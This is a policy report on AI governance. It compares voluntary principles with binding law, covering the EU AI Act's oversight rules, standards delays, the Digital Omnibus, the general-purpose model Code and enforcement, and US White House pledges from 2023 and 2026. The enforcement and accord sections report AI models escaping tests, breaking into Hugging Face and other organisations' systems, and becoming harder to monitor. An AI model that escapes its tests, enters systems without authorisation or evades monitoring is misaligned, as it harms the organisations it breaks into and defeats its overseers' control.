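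Legislators left the energy principle voluntary because they made a political choice about the Act's purpose, which was to protect people's safety and rights from particular systems. The principle being too vague to enforce doesn't explain the choice, since energy use is far easier to measure than fairness.

### Human oversight, from principle to penalty

In 2019 the expert group wrote that human oversight "may be achieved through governance mechanisms" and described three. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision, which the group thought was often neither possible nor desirable. A human on the loop can intervene during design and monitor the system in operation. A human in command oversees the system's wider effects and decides when to use it at all. The group added that the less a person could oversee a system, the more testing and stricter governance it needed.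 Developers could choose any of these arrangements, or none, without legal consequences.

Under the Act the choice is narrower. Take again the employer who buys software that ranks job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as of July 2026, places the first duty on the provider. It must design the software so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. It may build the controls into the product, specify controls for the employer to apply, or do both. The people overseeing the software must be able to:

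- understand its capacities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output;
- interpret the ranking correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it in any particular case;
- stop the system safely.

For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can lift that requirement for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate.

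Under *Article 26*, the employer must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and must support them. It must monitor the software and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. It must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help decide about them. If it has reason to think the software endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the vendor and the authority without undue delay and suspend use.

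The article on fines covers Article 14 only indirectly, through Article 16, which requires providers to ensure that their high-risk systems meet the Act's requirements, including human oversight. A vendor whose software gave recruiters no way to reverse a ranking could therefore be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. An employer that assigned oversight to an untrained assistant with no authority to disagree would breach Article 26, which carries the same maximum fine. The rejected applicant would not receive the fine, but she can complain to the authority and, if the decision significantly affected her, demand a clear explanation of the part the software played.

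On the scale from the first section, the rule has gained more in obligation and delegation than in precision. Article 14 requires that a person be able to override the ranking, but a recruiter who approves 300 rankings a day and never disagrees might technically comply. The controls need only be "appropriate and proportionate", and In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems*, an article for legal practitioners, finds the Act unclear about what companies that use AI must do. After a postponement in 2026, Article 26 applies to hiring tools only from 2 December 2027, so no case has yet settled the matter.

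### What companies wanted once the law was coming

Google and Microsoft had their own AI principles by 2018, and these looked much like the Commission's. In *Talking Past Each Other?*, a paper for the 2024 ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), Evers examined whether the three still agreed when faced with the prospect of binding law. She compared public documents from the Commission and the two companies, dated between 2017 and June 2023, including ethical principles, company blogs, and the companies' submissions on the 2020 White Paper and the 2021 draft Act. She asked whether the three used the same words, especially about transparency and fairness, and whether they meant the same things by them.

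In the voluntary period, the Commission and the companies used closely matching language, and meant similar enough things by it to avoid open conflict. But the Commission treated voluntary rules as preparation for law, while the companies treated them as sufficient, and this difference mattered later. Microsoft and Google also described transparency so abstractly that no one could tell whether they agreed with the Commission's more specific version.

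After the Commission announced its plans for legislation, the companies took more specific positions. All three wanted rules proportionate to risk, but Google and Microsoft preferred separate rules for each sector to a single law for all of them. They also wanted the law to specify results and let companies choose the methods, whereas the Commission prescribed how providers should manage their data. Evers concludes that the prospect of binding law pushed the companies "to reveal their genuine policy preferences".

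Their submissions on the draft Act also record lobbying on particular clauses. The draft required training data to be "free of errors and complete". Google answered that this was not technically feasible, and Microsoft explained that nobody can detect every mistake in, for example, self-reported information. The final Act requires data to be free of errors and complete only "to the best extent possible". Taylor Wessing's summary shows that the draft put poor data governance in the top tier of fines, alongside prohibited practices, at up to €30 million or 6% of turnover. The adopted Act moved it to the 3% tier.

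This sequence does not prove that the companies caused the changes. Their objection to the wording was right, because no large dataset is free of errors. Both companies also objected to a clause that gave authorities access to providers' datasets and source code, citing trade secrets, security and data protection. The 2024 Act kept the access, but an authority may demand source code only after other ways of checking the system have failed or proved insufficient.

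Evers acknowledges most of her study's limits. It covers two companies and only the first draft of the Act, one researcher chose and interpreted the passages, and the design cannot show that the proposal caused the shift. Part of the result also has a less suspicious explanation. A consultation on a draft law asks about particular clauses, so even a company that had been candid in 2018 would have become more specific in 2021. Submissions to a regulator are also advocacy, and may overstate what a company would refuse to accept. Still, the finding matters to any government that takes broad support for its principles as a sign that firms will support a law based on them, because neither company had to say in the voluntary period whether it would open its data to an inspector.

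### The case for conversion, and the objections

Metzinger favoured law because he thought AI needed rules that were "binding, enforceable" and democratically legitimate. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, another member, raised practical questions that guidelines leave open, such as who is liable when several companies contribute to a faulty decision. In its statement *Laying down the law on AI*, the digital rights group Access Now, which also had a member among the 52, called the guidelines only a first step.

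The Commission adds that people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision, which makes unfair treatment in hiring or public benefits difficult to prove under older laws. The Commission also had a commercial reason for the Act. Under Article 1, the Act is meant to improve the EU's internal market as well as to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. A company that sells in all 27 member countries would rather follow one set of rules than a different set in each country.

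Larsson's *On the Governance of Artificial Intelligence through Ethics Guidelines* identifies another weakness that law might correct. The 2019 guidelines were strong on values but weak on procedure, so it was often unclear how to carry them out. By this account, the voluntary stage was useful preparation because it gave the EU a shared vocabulary and let volunteer organisations test the assessment questions between June and December 2019. The European Commission published the revised questions in July 2020 as a self-assessment checklist.

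That checklist also illustrates the first objection. People disagree about what fairness requires, partly for moral reasons. When a legislature turns such a value into documents that a company must file, the company may complete the documents and stop thinking about the value. Evers found signs of this narrowing in the Commission's own texts. In 2019 the expert group had traced unfairness to human prejudice, poor governance and uncompetitive markets. In the 2021 draft, fairness had become largely a matter of bias in datasets. But an employer could use software trained on excellent data to discriminate, for example by applying a strict cut-off only to applicants from certain neighbourhoods.

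This objection has some force against the Act, but it gives little support to voluntary principles, because companies under voluntary rules narrowed fairness in the same way. Google and Microsoft both described it mainly as bias that engineers could correct, according to Evers. An inspector can at least check the filed documents against what the company did.

The second objection is that the Act borrows its method from product safety law, under which a manufacturer shows that a lift or a toy meets set requirements before selling it. This works well when the hazard is physical and the test is stable. An engineer can measure whether a lift's brakes hold a given load, and the result will be the same in Lisbon and Helsinki. But whether software that ranks job applicants violates someone's right to equal treatment depends on who applies, what the job is and how recruiters use the scores, much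 of which the vendor cannot know before the sale. Product law also accepts a tolerable level of risk across all users, but a low average risk does not help a person whose rights a company has violated. The vendor of a hiring tool also normally checks its own compliance, without an outside assessor.

Microsoft made part of this argument in its submission, saying that no one can fully "de-bias" a system or guarantee its fairness, and that testing during real use matters as much as good data. It concluded that the law should measure outcomes, such as whether a system works about equally well for different groups. That would address the objection better than data requirements do, but it would also leave companies more freedom over their methods, which Evers thinks is what they wanted.

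Legislators answered the objection partly by giving deployers their own duties. Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it, a step the expert group had recommended in 2019. According to Taylor Wessing, these deployers include public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. The requirement does not cover an ordinary private employer that uses software to rank job applicants.

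## What has happened since the AI Act became law

More than two years after the AI Act entered into force, vendors of hiring software don't have to follow its rules for high-risk systems. Those rules were due to apply from August 2026, but EU legislators postponed them shortly before the deadline. The rules for general-purpose models took effect on schedule, and the Commission has begun to enforce them. The Act's first two years are therefore better evidence about the delays and costs of hard law than about whether it reduces harm.

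### Why the high-risk rules depend on standards

The Act requires hiring software to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and its vendor to examine the training data for bias. It doesn't specify an error rate or a test. Engineers are supposed to supply those details through harmonised standards, in four steps:

1. The Commission asks two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the Act's requirements.
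2. Their committees draft the standards, and national standards bodies vote on them.
3. The Commission checks each standard against the Act and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.
4. Authorities then presume that a vendor following the standard has met the matching legal duty.

Most providers can still comply without a harmonised standard by devising their own tests. But providers of some biometric systems can check their own compliance only if they apply harmonised standards. Otherwise, they must hire an outside assessor.

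According to *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, the Commission requested the harmonised standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed it. In June 2025 the Commission updated its request and gave them until August, but they missed that deadline too. The first harmonised standard, on quality management at companies that provide AI systems, came out in October 2026. The rest were still under development.

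One likely cause is that the Commission ordered the standards seven months before negotiators agreed on the text of the Act, so the engineers began work without knowing exactly what the law would require. Legislators also had little power to hurry them, because CEN and CENELEC are private associations, companies employ many of the experts on their committees, and neither body faces a penalty for being late. Usual descriptions of the pacing problem leave out this weakness of co-regulation, which left private rule-makers still at work after Parliament had finished its part.

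National governments were late as well. Member states had until August 2025 to notify the Commission of their contact point for market surveillance. By March 2026 only eight of the 27 had done so, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Negotiators expected to agree in late April 2026, but Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that a dispute over products already covered by EU safety law delayed them. The Official Journal text of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* records that Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council, which represents national governments, approved it on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first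 high-risk duties would have applied.

| Rule | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| First eight prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Telling people that they are talking to a chatbot | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
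| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission had wanted the high-risk rules to start once it confirmed that standards and guidance were available, or in 2027 and 2028 at the latest. Legislators chose fixed dates instead. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but they will face the same difficulty again if the standards are still missing by then.

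The delay is longer for products that reach the market early. Under the European Union's amended rules, a vendor that launches a hiring tool before December 2027 can generally keep selling it without meeting the new requirements, as long as the vendor does not significantly change the design. Vendors therefore have a reason to launch early and to describe later updates as minor.

Legislators also weakened some duties permanently. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. A component that only improves convenience or performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people or property. Machinery moves from the Act's main high-risk regime to the machinery safety law, and the Commission must add comparable AI requirements to that law by August 2028.

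The Omnibus made the Act stricter in other respects. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against reading the Omnibus as a broad pause in regulation. It added the ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, which takes effect on 2 December 2026. The regulation has one prohibition for each kind of material, but the Commission counts them as one in its list of nine.

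The new bans cover general image generators as well as apps sold to produce such material. The provider of a general image generator breaks the law if the system foreseeably and reproducibly produces such material and the provider has not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. A user breaks the law only if their purpose is to produce the material. Legislators went from a proposal to a binding amendment in about eight months, which is slow compared with the OECD's revision of its principles but quick enough to address a harm that had recently become widespread.

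### What compliance might cost

The Commission's main public cost estimates come from the impact assessment that accompanied its draft of April 2021. For a high-risk system costing about €170,000, the Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost the provider €6,000 to €7,000 and that checking compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. Together that is about 5% to 9% of the system's price. The organisation using the system would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

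These figures are for a provider that already has a quality management system, the set of internal procedures through which a company controls its products. A supporting study for the Commission estimated that a company without one would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set it up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The small vendor in the previous section, with annual revenue of €4 million, would spend 5% to 8% of that revenue on the set-up alone. This is more than the maximum fine of €120,000 for ignoring the requirement, although an authority could order the vendor to take its product off the market. The Omnibus reduces this burden somewhat by letting all small and medium-sized companies use a simplified system, which the original Act allowed only for the very smallest.

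The estimates predate the chapter on general-purpose models and the duty of some deployers to assess effects on fundamental rights. They also exclude the cost of legal advice that companies buy while standards are missing, and of products that companies decide not to launch in Europe. They don't include the value of the harm the rules might prevent, so they cannot show whether the Act is worth its cost. In the Omnibus, legislators acknowledged a compliance burden "heavier than expected" and attributed it to late standards and late national preparations, but they gave no new figure. The high-risk duties have not yet applied, so nobody can compare the forecasts with the actual cost of full compliance.

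### A code for general-purpose models

For general-purpose models, the EU used a faster form of co-regulation. The Act requires every provider to document its models and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act says pose "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A Code of Practice explains how providers can meet these requirements. Independent experts drafted it for the Commission's AI Office, with comments from companies, academics and civil society groups. They finished it on 10 July 2025, about two months after the Act's deadline.

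The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to write a safety framework, test its models against it and report the results to the AI Office. About two dozen companies were on the first list of signatories in August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

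Signing the Code gives a company a recognised way to show that it meets its legal duties, but it is worth less than following a harmonised standard because it brings no presumption of conformity. Marcelin notes that the Commission has not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve the Code through a formal legal act, on the ground that its legal effect was limited.

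Meta is still bound by the Act even though it refused to sign the Code. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, reports that the AI Office expects providers to sign the Code or comply with its three chapters in another way. This legal backing is the main difference between the Code and the company policies in the second section. Anthropic could drop its promise to pause without breaking any law, but if it weakened its safety framework enough, the Commission could ask whether the company still met its duty to reduce systemic risk.

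It is less certain whether the Commission could tell. In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), The Future Society and other campaign groups point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. It had little capacity to do so at the start of enforcement, when the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

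### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, order changes and impose fines. In extreme cases it can take a model off the European market. The month before, OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic and Google later reported that their models had entered real companies' systems during security tests.

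The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). She did not name the recipients. The Office also opened channels for complaints from the public, reports from whistleblowers and objections from companies that build products on other firms' models.

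*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, declared the Act "fully enforced" and mentioned the possibility of recalling models. "Fully enforced" was an exaggeration, since the Omnibus had just postponed the high-risk duties. But by 9 October the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks, according to *KI-Angriffe* (dpa-AFX, 2026). In November it sent both companies further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

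Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the inquiry as an investigation and raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, and Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, both report that lawyers disagree about this. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, so a company could argue that an internal security test is exempt. The Commission could reply that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, or that the model was already on sale. If the company's argument succeeded, the Act would be weakest before a model's release, when developers know least about what it can do.

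By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced a fine for any provider of a general-purpose model. Four months is a short time for a case of this kind, so the lack of fines is not yet evidence of weak enforcement. The open letter's signatories want the Commission to go beyond requesting information by evaluating models and, if necessary, fining providers and removing models from the market.

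### Overregulation, capture or teething trouble

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, regards the postponement as a symptom of overregulation. She argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus delayed those demands while making changes "more cosmetic than real". She is largely right about the Omnibus in the case of hiring software, because vendors will face much the same requirements in December 2027 as they would have faced in August 2026. Her description fits machinery less well, since legislators moved it to a different law. The cost of a quality management system also suggests that the Act could be hard on small vendors. But her claim that the Act demands too much is still a prediction. So far, companies have struggled to prepare because the technical standards did not exist, and a much lighter law that relied on the same standards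 could have caused the same trouble.

Others see the influence of industry. Regulatory capture occurs when a legislature or regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. It is an important objection to hard law because it implies that a statute can lose its force once the public stops paying attention. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, an article by the public policy scholar Philip Haynes, reports that large technology companies lobbied for simpler rules and more time, while some civil society organisations called the Omnibus a retreat from consumer and human rights. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, complained that too much regulation was holding back industrial uses of AI. Banks, which use AI to score borrowers, welcomed the delay, according to *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026).

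The companies that lobbied got more time, but this doesn't prove that lobbying was the cause, because the standards were in fact missing. Other parts of the Omnibus also fit the capture account poorly. Legislators added prohibitions, gave the AI Office more responsibility for systems built by the large model developers, and let enforcement against those developers begin on time. The change for machinery is better evidence of influence, though it mainly helps manufacturers, not the technology companies critics usually have in mind.

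Regulatory capture is also a weak argument for preferring voluntary principles, because they let a company write its own rules without lobbying anyone. Google removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance in a day. Companies that wanted the high-risk duties postponed had to wait for a public proposal, months of negotiation and votes in two institutions, and opponents used the same process to obtain new bans.

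The more ordinary explanation is that the EU was writing the first comprehensive AI law, set an optimistic timetable for the technical work, and corrected it when the work ran late. The experience with general-purpose models supports this. The AI Office managed the drafting of the Code itself, and the Code was two months late, compared with more than a year for the technical work on the high-risk rules. The legal duties for general-purpose models also started on time. The high-risk rules seem to have stalled more because of how the EU chose to fill in the details than because they were binding.

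Preparations have continued since the postponement. In November 2026 the Commission published a draft template for the fundamental rights assessments that some deployers will have to complete, and invited comments until 15 January 2027. But a government can blame delays on early difficulties for only so long. If the standards are ready by December 2027 and legislators postpone the duties again, lobbying will be a much more plausible explanation. If companies have the standards and still cannot comply at a reasonable cost, Raposo's case will be considerably stronger.

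## Voluntary pledges at the White House in 2023 and 2026

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act. Two presidents with very different views of regulation have instead asked the largest AI companies for promises. Joe Biden's administration obtained the first set in 2023, and Donald Trump signed another with six companies in September 2026. Researchers have scored companies on the 2023 promises, and the results give some idea of what to expect from the 2026 ones.

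### Eight commitments in 2023

In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined in September, including Adobe, IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, and Apple followed in July 2024. They agreed to:

- test their models for dangerous abilities, partly with outside testers, a practice known as red-teaming;
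- share information about risks with governments and with one another;
- protect model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, against theft;
- reward outsiders who report security flaws;
- mark AI-generated sound and images so that people can identify them;
- publish what their models can and cannot do;
- study risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
- use AI to work on major problems such as climate change and cancer.

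The companies intended to follow the commitments until regulation covered the same issues. The July version applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company could comply without changing an existing product. In September the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the signatory's own best one.

Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI after returning to office in January 2025, but the voluntary commitments stayed in place. Such commitments can outlast the administration that asked for them, though the next administration may have little interest in checking whether companies keep them.

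### How the companies scored

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's own wording for each. They looked for evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company earned a point for each indicator its documents showed it had met. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. Vague wording in the commitments caused much of the disagreement.

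The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. Extra time probably explains little of that gap, since both groups had more than 15 months. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better, in which case the scores partly measure which companies found the promises easy to make.

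Companies did worst on protecting model weights, even though someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. This is partly because the White House asked the same of every company, and some develop few models of their own. Companies averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, which is more surprising because a company that offers such rewards normally wants people to know about them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

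Companies scored highest on marking AI-generated sound and images, with an average of 92%. But half of them received the points automatically because they made no models that produce sound or images. The other eight averaged 84%.

None of these figures measures compliance directly. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and in only one of the eight commitments did companies promise to publish anything. A company may have excellent protection against theft and good reasons not to describe it in detail. Still, at least one company met each of the indicators on weight security, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves. Some other scores were generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

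The study also cannot establish what difference the promises made, because Wang and colleagues did not score the same companies before they signed, or similar companies that never signed. For example, every company earned the point for describing what its models can do, but companies describe their models anyway to sell them. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the uncertainty to the design of the commitments, because nobody had created a way to monitor them. They recommend that future pledges be precise, suit each company's role and let the public verify what companies have done, for instance through a report six months after signing.

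### An invitation to submit models for review

Trump's administration first relaxed federal oversight of AI, then moved some way back towards it with Executive Order 14409, a cybersecurity order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, describes the order as a scaled-back version of a draft that Trump had rejected on 21 May, hours before he was due to sign it. His former AI adviser David Sacks had reportedly raised concerns.

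The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a review process with four parts:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of models' advanced cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
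2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets that threshold.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
4. The developer and the government can choose together which partners receive early access.

A developer can decline to take part. The order also bars agencies from using its section on frontier models as authority to require permission before a developer builds or releases such a model. Congress could still create a licensing system by statute.

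*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls this the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before deployment. It considers the order voluntary in form but stresses the extent of the procedures the order creates, including the NSA's tests. A later Congress that wanted compulsory reviews could build on these procedures.

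However, the review covers only cyberattacks and defences, so a model would not reach the threshold just because it could help someone make a biological weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for legislators, identifies other possible gaps. A major developer might refuse to take part, the NSA might define covered models too narrowly, or 30 days might be too short to find the risks. The order also relied on existing budgets, leaving it unclear how agencies would pay for some of the work.

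BGR called the voluntary framework a workable starting point, while Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat who co-chairs the congressional AI caucus, criticised the order, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. In the Federation of American Scientists essay *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026), Mingyan (Iris) Liu treats the order as a textbook example of soft law. Liu accepts the usual arguments for soft law but worries that the government will keep this temporary arrangement indefinitely.

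"Voluntary" may also overstate how free the companies are. The Congressional Research Service notes that the same administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber abilities. A company that knows this may hesitate to refuse a review. That pressure would make the invitation more effective than its wording suggests, but firms would face it without the published criteria and rights of appeal that a good statute would provide.

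### The incidents before the September accord

In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed the break-in at Hugging Face described in the previous section, and more disclosures followed. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta also reported a testing incident, and one of OpenAI's incidents involved the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Several AI developers called for a slower pace of frontier development.

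The Hugging Face incident led to a class action against OpenAI in a San Francisco court. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the plaintiffs' lawyers allege the break-in violated a California law on computer access and fraud. They also argue that OpenAI cannot excuse itself by saying its models acted autonomously. The case relies on existing law, so it could lead to a penalty for a developer without any new AI regulation.

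On 29 September, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI had the highest score in Wang and colleagues' study and was one of only two companies that showed they had tested for every risk on the White House's list, including cyberattacks. It did not earn the point for empowering its trust and safety teams. The study ended about a year and a half before the Hugging Face incident, so it could not have assessed the models involved. Still, the contrast is a reason not to treat a good score for published activity as evidence that managers will act on a warning.

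### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

The same day, Trump met the heads of the AI companies at the White House, and they signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The White House also calls it the Accord on Super Intelligence, because Trump had just ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia.

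Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a wire report, reproduces most of the short text. Each company undertakes to set up four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what the company's models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
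2. An internal team with the necessary authority makes sure that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

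The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards as models become more capable. They accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and promised to carry out the steps whether or not anyone required it.

The accord contains no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and, as quoted in CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026), compared it to a constitution. Unlike a constitution, which courts interpret, the accord gives no outside body the authority to decide whether a company has broken its commitments. It scores close to zero for legal obligation on the scale from the first section.

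The new accord does improve on the 2023 commitments in one respect, because it provides for monitoring by an outside auditor and a board committee. Wang and colleagues had found no mechanism for monitoring the earlier promises. But only six companies signed the new accord, compared with 16 in 2023. Five of the six had also signed in 2023, but Microsoft and Amazon, which had both scored well above the average, did not sign again.

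### The case for the pact

The most obvious advantage of voluntary pledges is speed. The companies and the White House agreed on a text about two months after OpenAI confirmed the Hugging Face break-in, while Congress was at an impasse. Duball reports that the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, considered the principles in an earlier congressional report on AI "rendered obsolete" by technical progress and described consensus as elusive. A statute that listed particular security controls could also have become obsolete. But the agreement is only useful if companies change how they work, and the one-page September document set no dates for doing so.

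Trump also appealed to the companies' expertise, telling reporters that frontier models are complex and very hard for outsiders to get into. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vice President JD Vance similarly preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. A developer does know its own systems best and can change a control overnight. But the accord relies on outside auditors, and the June order relies on the NSA to test models, so the administration evidently believes that some outsiders can judge them. The companies' expertise is a better reason to consult them about the rules than to leave enforcement to them.

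Other supporters present the pact as a beginning. Zuckerberg told reporters that it was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei, the most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development, also called it "a start". Sacks sounded more satisfied and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the framework in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

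These supporters may want different things next. If the accord is a first step, someone has to decide when to take the next one, but the clause about future laws includes no date or triggering event. Duball reports that Trump continues to oppose federal legislation. Members of Congress have proposed binding rules, but none has become law. Liu's essay, written before the September meeting, describes the risk that voluntary commitments could continue for a decade without producing any enforceable accountability.

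Huang also said that developers were "moving together as one". Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause partly on the ground that careless rivals would carry on. A pact among the leading companies could in principle solve that problem by making them all accept the same burden. But the four layers do not limit the pace of development, so this pact leaves the race largely unchanged. A company that had not signed could also gain an advantage by skipping the audits.

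### The case against it

Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, objects that promises do not change the incentives. In remarks that Duball quotes from NPR, he argues that reducing the harms of AI requires "robust legal liability", regulation and a change in the race that drives developers to make unsafe decisions. He says developers gain from releasing a model early, while the American public bears the consequences. The reports about OpenAI, if accurate, fit his argument because the company already had employees who saw the danger. The accord's internal team would help only if executives could not overrule it, which the companies have not promised.

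Existing law might supply some enforcement, since the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that publicly adopts a code and then ignores it (see the first section). But Trump named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with bad actors and, as Duball notes, left out the Commission. Private lawsuits depend less on the president's preferences. Anthropic warned prospective investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and said it was unclear which laws might apply. Such uncertainty may make a company careful, but it gives engineers little guidance on which controls they need.

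The companies have also not agreed on how to measure compliance. Under the accord, auditors assess whether controls operate "as intended", and each company decides what its own controls are intended to do. If a developer plans to review its models' security alerts once a month, an auditor could confirm that staff do so and report that the control works, even if an escaped model could do serious damage in an afternoon. Companies choose and pay their financial auditors too, but those auditors apply accounting standards that the companies did not write.

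Wang and colleagues' recommendations suggest that a stronger text would have specified which evidence shows that a company has met each commitment, and distinguished a company such as Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, from one whose main business is building frontier models. It would also have required public reports. Under the accord, the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires the findings to be published. A later team of researchers might therefore have to give zeros again without knowing whether a company failed to meet a commitment or met it without disclosing the evidence.

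### What the signatories have done since

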